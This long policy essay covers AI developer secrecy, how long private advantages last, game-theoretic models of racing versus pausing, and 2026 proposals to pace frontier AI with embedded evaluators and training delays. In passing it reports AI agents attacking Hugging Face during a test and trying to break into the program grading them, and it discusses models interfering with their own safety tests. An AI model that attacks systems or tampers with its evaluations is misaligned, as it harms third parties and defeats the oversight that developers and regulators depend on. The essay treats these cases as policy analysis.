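In an early email quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly starts to improve very fast. If a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he reasoned, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Until then, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped OpenAI recruit.

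Most of the industry has since become more secretive, whether for safety or for profit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, from their main sources of data to the energy they used in training. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between two and six points each.

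These scores aren't strictly comparable from year to year. Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions for 2025 and scored some companies for the first time. They also had to look up the practices of six companies themselves, because some important developers didn't submit reports. But part of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

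Companies disclose least about training data, training compute and how customers use their models. Data has been a weak area in all three years of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The risk of copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, gives developers a reason to say little about their data. Developers that publish a model's weights aren't necessarily open about how they trained it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points on the index.

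Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the index's ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Each company has its own reasons for secrecy, so premise 1, that methods are public or soon leak, can become less true without any agreement among the leaders. But the index counts only what companies publish, and a skilled rival can find out much more.

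### How secrets get out

A method is harder to guard than a trained model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that a developer can keep a model's weights on secured servers, but its methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to pass on by telephone.

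The RAND team listed 44 ways to obtain such methods and consulted 20 experts on AI and security, who worried most about people. Researchers change jobs, and may not realise that something they know is a trade secret. They also talk to colleagues from other firms at conferences and dinners, where a spy can draw them out with friendly questions. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* claims that a spy only needs to go to a party in San Francisco or look through an office window.

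People can learn some secrets by using a product. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned at length before answering, but a trick that makes training more stable may leave no visible trace. Others are stolen. In 2025 the US Justice Department accused an employee of a large technology company of uploading the company's confidential technical information before leaving to start a business. A coding assistant that can read all of a firm's software may also leak restricted methods by suggesting them to staff who aren't supposed to see them.

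A thief can use a stolen model immediately, but needs compute, data and engineers to apply a stolen method, which can then improve every model the thief goes on to build. A thief without those resources could still sell the method. Leaks of methods therefore mostly narrow the gap between leaders and well-equipped rivals. *Lock Down the Labs* argues that within a few years breakthroughs in methods will be worth more than 10 or 100 times as many chips. That hadn't happened by early 2025, judging by Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models.

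Better security is possible but makes research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security. At the third, a firm restricts each team's files to that team and shares only summaries with sensitive details removed. At the fifth, teams work in separate shielded buildings, nobody works on the methods from home, and researchers must wait before moving to another team. The top two levels would probably change how a developer operates and might require government help. They would be especially awkward for a joint project, because its members would have to let one another's staff see the methods they were trying to protect.

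### How long a private advantage lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. An advantage can end when someone else discovers the same method or a better one replaces it.

Earlier estimates of progress in public methods give a rough idea of the second. If a secret method cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor a, and public methods cut it by a factor g every year, the public methods will do as well after

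log(a) / log(g)

years. A secret that halves the compute is then worth about eight months if public methods improve threefold a year, and less than four if they improve tenfold. One that cuts the compute tenfold is worth 25 months in the first case and 12 in the second. These are upper limits, because someone may find the secret sooner. But a firm that keeps discovering new methods can stay ahead even though each of them soon loses its value.

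*How useful is the information you get* (Buck, 2026) asks how many months ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to an AI safety researcher outside the big firms as a job at a frontier developer. Buck guesses 2.5 months, close to the median answer from the company staff he asked. However, he was thinking of information that helps make AI safe, and he considers new training methods the least important part of that. Someone trying to build a rival model would probably value those methods much more.

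Buck's examples also show how much a firm can gain by delaying a release. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It had an early version of the method behind o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months, until it released o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Measured from November 2023, OpenAI's advantage lasted 14 months, but outsiders could see only the four months between the releases. The early version was presumably weaker than o1, so OpenAI was not 14 months ahead the whole time.

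Leading developers can also hold the same secrets without agreeing to share them. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the best balance between a model's size and its training data when DeepMind published it in a paper on the Chinchilla model, so the paper was mainly news to everyone else. But Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method behind o1.

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from about April 2025, guesses that developers typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. The table below compares these estimates.

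| Source | What it measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | How long a new method stays valuable | Weeks to years |
| Buck | How far ahead company staff are in information useful for safety | 2.5 months |
| Buck | GPT-4, from main training to release | About 7 months |
| Buck | o1, from early version to release | 10 months |
| *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* | New capabilities, from first existence to announcement | 3 to 9 months |

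Apart from the two release histories, these are judgements by people who follow the industry closely. They are consistent with a private advantage of several months, which would help a price cartel but would be a weak basis for a long pause.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) expected the race to become closer if developers promptly released their source code and published their algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same ideas, the main remaining differences are in compute and data, so more developers can get near the frontier. Open code has the same effect and also saves rivals the work of turning ideas into programs.

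A closer race makes it harder for the leader to pause. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise ready. If rivals are less than six months behind, a leader that does the work may lose its lead to someone less careful. A safety measure that makes the leader's system much slower than its rivals' would also put that lead at risk. With more developers near the frontier, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for them all to agree not to.

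Bostrom thought open science and code would usually make a monopoly less likely, because no single developer would get far ahead. The exception is a world in which computing power is plentiful and the winner depends on one last idea. In closed development, a team has to make every discovery itself, so a large team's advantage is more than proportional to its size. If a team's chance of winning rises with the square of its size, a team of 1,000 is 10,000 times as likely to win as a team of ten. If everyone shares the earlier discoveries, each team's chance might be proportional to its size, making the large team only 100 times as likely to win. A small group would then have a better chance of gaining a monopoly.

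Openness about capability means telling people what AI systems can do and what developers expect next, without explaining how to build them. It does less than open science or code to help rivals catch up with the leader, though Bostrom warned that it might make them race harder. It also helps a government see when and where to step in, which makes a state takeover of a leading project more likely. A takeover could end a private monopoly or replace it with a public one. Open science and code make a takeover less likely because they spread the technology more widely and leave less for a government to seize.

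Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, much as Sutskever proposed. Early openness has little downside if the information would have spread anyway before the dangerous stage. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI. Like Hanson, Bostrom suggested that developers could give themselves less reason to race by owning shares in one another or working together.

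He called his analysis tentative, and it doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. His view of openness depends partly on whether people alive today matter more than future generations, since today's people would gain most from faster progress. He also described computing power as fairly widely distributed, but five American companies now own most of the world's AI compute, so open methods do less to spread power than he expected. His worry about pausing still applies. If followers six to ten months behind kept moving at full speed, the leader would have barely enough time for the safety work in his example.

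### Models that stay inside the firm

Competition now discourages developers from holding models back as long as OpenAI once did. Buck thinks developers generally release a model soon after training and testing it, so their staff learn about new capabilities only slightly before the public.

Anthropic's Mythos was an exception in 2026. Anthropic published the results of its tests about a month after its staff started using the model, but it limited outside access to selected organisations in a security programme called Project Glasswing. Other outsiders therefore learned what such a model could do before they could try it.

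A rival can use test results to see which skills have improved, but not to learn how to get the same results or to distil the model. Restricting access to a few customers also prevents distillation, as long as none of them passes on the model's outputs. Anthropic still gives up the income from everyone else who would have paid to use the model.

A developer can also reveal less about a model it does release. Buck points out that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as research assistants and programming tools, instead of direct access to a model. Customers see what the product delivers but may not know exactly what the model did to produce it. Developers have a reason to keep doing this, because finished products have higher profit margins.

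Some information reaches governments without reaching competitors. California's SB-53 law requires developers to report every three months to the state's emergency services office on risks from models they use internally. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes that developers publish the scores of their best internal models and their reasons for thinking them safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. They would still keep the weights secret.

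The essay predicts that rivals will go as fast as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress, a change from its author's earlier view that openness would intensify the race. If that's right, openness about capability does less harm than Bostrom feared. The argument is weaker for a developer that hasn't yet decided how much to spend, since news of a breakthrough could persuade it or its investors to spend more.

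### Does a private lead compound?

The most valuable use of an unreleased model may be to help build the next one. If the leading developer's private model speeds up its research more than rivals' models speed up theirs, its lead keeps growing even if they all have the same number of chips.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so the share of research that Claude leads is a more relevant measure. In September, the company said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

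OpenAI announced that month, also based on its own measurements, that it had an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

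A simple calculation shows what such figures could mean for a lead. Suppose that AI does a share f of the research instantly, and the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. With f = 0.26 the answer is 1.35. A rival without any such help would fall behind by about four more months each year. If f rose to 0.5, research would go twice as fast, and at 0.9 it would go ten times as fast, so a lead that grows slowly at first could later grow very quickly.

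The calculation probably overstates the present effect, because Claude's work takes time, people have to check it, and experiments still have to wait for chips. But it also leaves out Claude's help with the other 74% of the work. The assumption that the rival has no help is the least realistic, because Anthropic sells models that competitors can use for research. To make its lead compound, a developer would have to keep its best research model to itself or have many more chips to run it on.

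Independent evidence gives less reason to expect runaway progress soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The test was very small, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026. AI may be speeding up research just enough to offset the growing difficulty of further progress, or its effects may not have shown up yet. There is little sign so far that any one developer's private lead is compounding.

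The information advantage that company staff have over outsiders could change quickly. Buck expects them to lose some of it in the near term because competition forces early releases. But if one developer's AI greatly speeds up its research and puts it safely ahead, that developer will have less need to release anything, and outsiders would then know least when progress was fastest.

Some people think that such an acceleration, often called an intelligence explosion, could happen entirely in secret. The developer would have good reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement might frighten the public, prompt the government to intervene, make rivals race harder and attract thieves. It could earn money from its older models while using the best ones for research. It would also need fewer employees, so fewer could leak its secrets. The AI systems that replaced them couldn't quit, and the firm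 could read everything they wrote and erase their memories.

Secrecy would be difficult but not impossible. Sceptics point out that satellites can photograph large data centres, employees talk, and investors want evidence of customers and revenue. Some models may also need feedback from users to improve. But a data centre full of automated researchers looks much like one that serves customers, and the developer could build it before the explosion began. If an employee did raise the alarm, the public might dismiss the warning as the usual AI hype.

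*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few teams, the company's leaders and some officials would know about an AGI trained in secret for the first few months. Its author doubts that rival states would stay ignorant for long. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Similarly, the Chinese government might know more about an American developer's progress than the American public does.

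Rivals could not copy an unreleased system that speeds up AI research just by knowing about it, and delays before release would matter more than they do today. If internal research ran at three times the present pace, an ordinary delay of three to nine months would hide 9 to 27 months of progress at today's rate. A member of a pacing agreement that reached this stage first would have a strong reason to continue in secret, and its partners could not rely on its released models to detect this.

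## Whether members would keep to a pact

If outsiders were far enough behind to ignore, frontier developers in a pacing agreement could slow down together without losing ground to anyone else. But each member would still be the others' most dangerous competitor, with the staff, chips and private methods to speed up again at any time.

### Why cheating is more tempting in a race

A price war is a weak threat against a member that could gain a lasting lead by cheating. A developer that breaks a pacing agreement might gain such a lead, because a better model could also speed up its research.

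The repeated-game condition for a stable cartel is easy to extend to this case. Suppose a cheat takes the group's whole profit at once and has a probability q of getting so far ahead that it keeps that profit for good. Otherwise the agreement collapses and everyone earns nothing from then on. With n members and a discount factor of δ, cheating doesn't pay if

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

At a discount factor of 0.95, four members can keep their agreement only while q, the chance of an unbeatable lead, is below about 21%, and two members only while it is below 47%. The same limits apply to the chance, per period, that a permanent outsider arrives. So even with no outsiders, a modest chance of an unbeatable lead is enough to break up a group of four.

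Developers in a race also have a reason for restraint that members of a price cartel lack. If careless development could end in a disaster for everyone, a developer that cheats may be harmed too. Economists and philosophers have built several models of when the fear of disaster outweighs the temptation to get ahead.

### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a contest among n teams, each of which has a capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A safer team is more likely to avoid disaster but works more slowly, so each team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. If a disaster follows, every team gets nothing.

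Any team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its rivals to do the same. The danger can also grow when teams know more about each other, because a team that knows too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls this an information hazard.

To see why, suppose in a simple version that a team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, that losing teams get nothing even if the winner's AI is safe, and that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second. If it chose a higher level, the second team could beat it by taking no precautions. With n teams, the average lead is 1/(n + 1).

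Now suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε, which is worth εs. But it gives up ε of safety in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/n.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster, everyone knows every capability |
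|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The percentages depend on the invented scale, but the comparison is useful. Teams that know they are almost level have to abandon nearly all their precautions, while teams that don't know how they compare can't be sure that cutting safety will gain them anything.

This is only a weak argument against letting members of a pact inspect one another, because the teams in this model choose once, can't respond to each other and have no agreement to keep. Learning that a partner has kept its promise gives a developer a reason to keep its own, even though learning that a rival has drawn level gives it a reason to hurry. An inspector could report whether each member was complying without telling the others how good its models were.

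### Trust and slow news

Firms in a real race can watch each other and react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, which they can do only once. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Developing the technology risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe.

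In the simplest case, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a constant rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and the hazard rate of disaster is λ. (A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means about a 39% chance of disaster in a given year.) If λ is below α, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but if λ is above α, it wants to stop as long as its rival stops too.

The second condition is hard to meet. If further progress would raise a firm's profit by 50% a year, the yearly chance of disaster has to exceed 39% before the firm wants to stop. The threshold is this high because the firm loses only its own profits in a disaster. Executives who also cared about other people's lives would stop at a much lower risk, so a pact depends on how dangerous its members think the work is and how much they care about harm to others.

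Suppose the danger does pass that bar. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, and both know that they are both rational, neither goes beyond the point where stopping becomes worthwhile. If the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime and is still exposed to the risk its rival creates. The firms can then get stuck racing for ever if news arrives at a rate slower than

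rα / (λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which they discount future profits. With one set of values from the paper (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), and taking the unit of time as a year, this means an average delay of more than 15 years. Even a mediocre inspector could do better than that.

Doubts about whether a rival is rational do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy type" that never stops racing, and they define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. When trust is low, the firms always race to disaster. When it is moderate, they might race or stop at once. When it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

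Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help a pact hold. If two firms have agreed to stop on the same day, each can carry on a little longer to check that the other has really stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. By the paper's figures, an agreement to stop together can work if news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, waiting to check is too tempting and both firms race. If it takes less than 7 months, a rational firm does better to stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

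In *Import AI 468*, Clark concludes from the paper that a slowdown requires both trust and transparency. That is right, but the example requires very little trust. An 8% chance that the rival is rational is enough because λ = 1 implies a 63% chance of disaster each year. If λ is 0.6 and news takes three months, each firm has to believe there is about a 16% chance that its rival is rational. If λ is less than 0.5, the firms won't stop however much they trust each other.

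### Pausing until safety catches up

A pacing agreement wouldn't normally require anyone to stop for good, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each of two firms choose its speed at every moment and restart whenever it likes. They assume that safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. There is a risk of disaster only while the better of the two firms' models is ahead of what safety research can handle, and this risk continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

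Both firms do better pacing together than racing together if the average danger of racing, expressed as a constant hazard rate, is at least

(1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose progress raises a firm's profit by 50% a year, its rival's progress takes away 45%, and safety research moves at half speed. Both firms do better by pacing together once the risk reaches about 2.5% a year, because most of what each firm gains by racing is taken from the other. But a firm that raced alone would keep the whole 50%, so a pact could still fail at that level of risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low enough, can settle into either racing or pacing when it is moderate, and pace when it is high. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing more likely.

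In one proposed version of pacing, the leading firm goes a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits, while the firm behind it races until it catches up. This makes an agreement easier for a weaker member to accept and harder for a leader whose investors expect it to stay ahead.

The paper also examines what happens when a firm can keep new capabilities to itself before releasing them. The longer it can do this, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. This is probably the paper's most relevant result, because developers have held back some models for many months.

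### When countries would rather pause

In a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Roussel and colleagues, most of them philosophers at KU Leuven, model two states that each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Whether pausing is in a state's interest then depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

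Depending on these values, the states end up in one of four situations, which the preprint calls worlds.

- In *Safe Harmony*, both prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- In *Preemption*, both race, because each fears the other's advantage more than the catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

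A simplified example produces the first three. Let a safe win be worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe −C to both states. Two evenly matched states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 90% of the time (an invented figure). When its rival pauses, a state gets 0.5 by pausing too, or 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) by racing, so pausing is better if C is above about 2. When its rival races, pausing is better only if C is above about 22. The states are therefore in Preemption when C is below about 2, Safe Harmony when it is above about 22, and Trust in between.

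The second threshold is so much higher because a state that pauses alone hardly makes itself safer. Its reckless rival will probably win anyway, so pausing reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 13.5%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a more extreme case, in which the fear of coming second leads rivals to race as if there were no risk, however large the shared disaster.

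Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a pause now, but that it is growing as more people come to see superintelligence as dangerous. One of them is from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely, and another has posts at both the institute and KU Leuven. These ties don't affect the mathematics, but they are a reason to treat the claim about public opinion with care. The model also depends on what decision-makers fear, which polls of citizens don't measure.

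The same reasoning can apply to firms, but a firm that comes second can usually still sell its product, so it loses less than a state might. This makes a pause easier to sustain. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, may also have led executives to expect more harm from a disaster.

### What members could check

Developers could promise several different things, and some promises are easier to check than others.

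| Promise | What an inspector could look at | How a member could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Release no new model before a certain date | The release itself, which is public | Use the model privately |
| Train no model with more than a set amount of compute | Chips, electricity use and records of training runs | Rent chips elsewhere, or get more from each chip |
| Pause if a test shows a dangerous ability | The test results | Choose easy tests |
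| Keep a new model out of research for a fixed period | Records of what the model has worked on | Describe the work as safety research |

Release dates are the easiest to monitor but reveal the least, since a developer could keep building more advanced models in private. With a limit on compute, an inspector can check the physical chips. But a developer can use the same chips to train a model or serve customers, so the inspector also needs records from inside the data centre.

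A pause that depends on tests is less reliable if a model can interfere with its own test, because a good result then doesn't prove that it is safe to continue. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express opinion article on the September pacing proposal, says that the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

Most of these promises therefore depend on having someone inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside bank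 staff.

The comparison with bank supervisors has drawn a lot of criticism. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The New Indian Express article adds that the state employs bank supervisors, whereas an AI evaluator works under contract to the company it is checking, and that company keeps a narrow power to remove material from the evaluator's reports. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That much money would give Accenture a reason not to upset its client.

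The American Conservative also objects to METR, the research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident and that Amodei cites as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. These links would matter in a pact because OpenAI and Google would have to trust METR's reports on Anthropic, but the links don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

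Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but shown them less than an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. Members of a pact would be even more cautious if they shared evaluators, who would know every member's best methods.

### Can anyone measure self-improvement?

Developers already use AI to help build its successors. This is the hardest activity to verify and the one that worries Amodei most, because he fears it will soon make progress too fast for anyone to control. He points to the SALT agreements, which capped the number of US and Soviet missiles, as a model for limiting the speed of progress.

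The New Indian Express article argues that the comparison with missile limits fails because satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. It suggests the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a better example. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. By the same logic, developers should promise only what others can check.

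One reply is that an evaluator inside the company could see which models its researchers use, how long experiments take and when a training run begins. These observations wouldn't give a single number for the rate of progress, but a pact could set limits on something simpler.

Amodei's second proposal would require developers to wait a fixed time before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and an inspector could check the wait against a calendar. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to extend the period.

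The comparison works quite well because a fixed wait slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress. If a developer takes T days to produce each generation of model and must then wait w days, it moves at T / (T + w) of its former speed.

| Time to produce each generation | Speed with a 14-day wait | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96% | 86% | 80% |
| 4 months | 90% | 67% | 57% |
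| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

These speeds assume that research stops during the wait. The developer could continue its research using its previous model, so the actual slowdown would be smaller. A 90-day wait would still limit a developer to about four generations a year, however quickly its AI worked.

A member could get round the rule by making bigger improvements in each generation or by arguing that a new model doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic's own rule also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability. The two often overlap, because a better way of finding a model's mistakes can also help make it more capable.

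### Statements about pacing in 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes this exchange, along with Amodei's reply that he would prefer a pause too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Anthropic took a similar position in a report on self-improving AI, which said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

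A firm that promises to pause if all its rivals do gives up nothing until they all agree. By making the promise, it at least tells them that it sees the problem as one of trust and doesn't simply want to race.

More people took up the idea over the summer and autumn. An open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter didn't oblige any of their employers to slow down.

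In his September essay, Amodei called for action because he thought progress had been much faster since about the summer, and he feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down by a year or two would give researchers time to study today's models, which show many more of the relevant problems than the 2023 models did. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having developers in democratic countries agree on limits, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The limits agreed among developers would need government support, partly for legal reasons.

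Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should pace frontier development and promised to let in evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that neither had endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Hassabis was also supportive. None of them named a rate of progress they would accept.

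Such support may not count for much. In August, according to the New Indian Express article, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned President Trump and stopped a plan for the industry to set up its own regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Musk, who owns SpaceXAI, endorsed Amodei's essay the following month, but in three words that didn't commit him to anything. The two positions are compatible if he supports a slower pace but not that particular regulator.

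The governments were less encouraging. According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leaders called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". If those statements reflect what the two governments believe, they value winning very highly, which leaves less room for a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model.

### What developers actually did

Amodei (2026) makes more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He asks for American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without people, and pacing of the frontier. He also lists steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The training delay was the one that made the news, including in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,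 2026).

Anthropic put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would have used up almost half of that lead. Against Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, it would have used up between an eighth and a quarter.

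The company also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably, and introduced its 14-day rule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says it also moved a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Staff are expensive and hard to replace, so moving them shows commitment more convincingly than signing a pact does.

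Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, is unconvinced. Outsiders never saw the original date for the training run and won't see the new run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The company also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

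The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, dated 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month, and warned that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something. But investors can't use the prospectus to make the company delay its next training run.

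Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Freedom Bunker, Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on an index of programming agents. Google didn't break a promise by releasing these models, because it hadn't made one, and it had presumably begun work on them before it could have known about Anthropic's delay. A better test will be whether Google and others put off any training runs in 2027.

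None of these steps created an obligation between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI can each dismiss their evaluators, and Anthropic can shorten its own waiting period. The White House accord that several developers signed in September encourages similar measures, but it is voluntary. By the end of November, the pacing movement therefore had many supporters, and a few firms had made sacrifices individually, but there was no agreement that developers could keep or break.

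People who take the danger seriously disagree about whether acting alone is wise. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that AI research should pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and that the government should then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refuses, developers should go as slowly as they can without losing their lead. He thinks making AI very safe will take many years, far longer than that lead would last. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, the United States would stop first and gamble that China will follow. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

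### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics from several political camps suspect that the leading developers want to slow frontier AI development because they are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The American Conservative calls the proposal a cartel, arguing that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules and that new ones would never get started.

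A requirement to obtain a certificate before releasing a model above a certain capability could favor companies that already have one, because they can go on selling while challengers pay for tests and wait. The New Indian Express article cites Stigler's later argument that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. It also gives a reason to doubt that the argument applies in this case. The US Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company doesn't usually control a government that is punishing it.

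A limit that applied only to the most capable models might help challengers instead. If the rules hold back only the three best developers, a smaller company can keep improving at full speed until it reaches their level. It can also hire researchers who have grown impatient and sell to customers who want a newer model than the leaders may offer. The leaders would give up part of their advantage, which is the opposite of what a cartel tries to do. But Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which suggests he didn't expect challengers to gain much.

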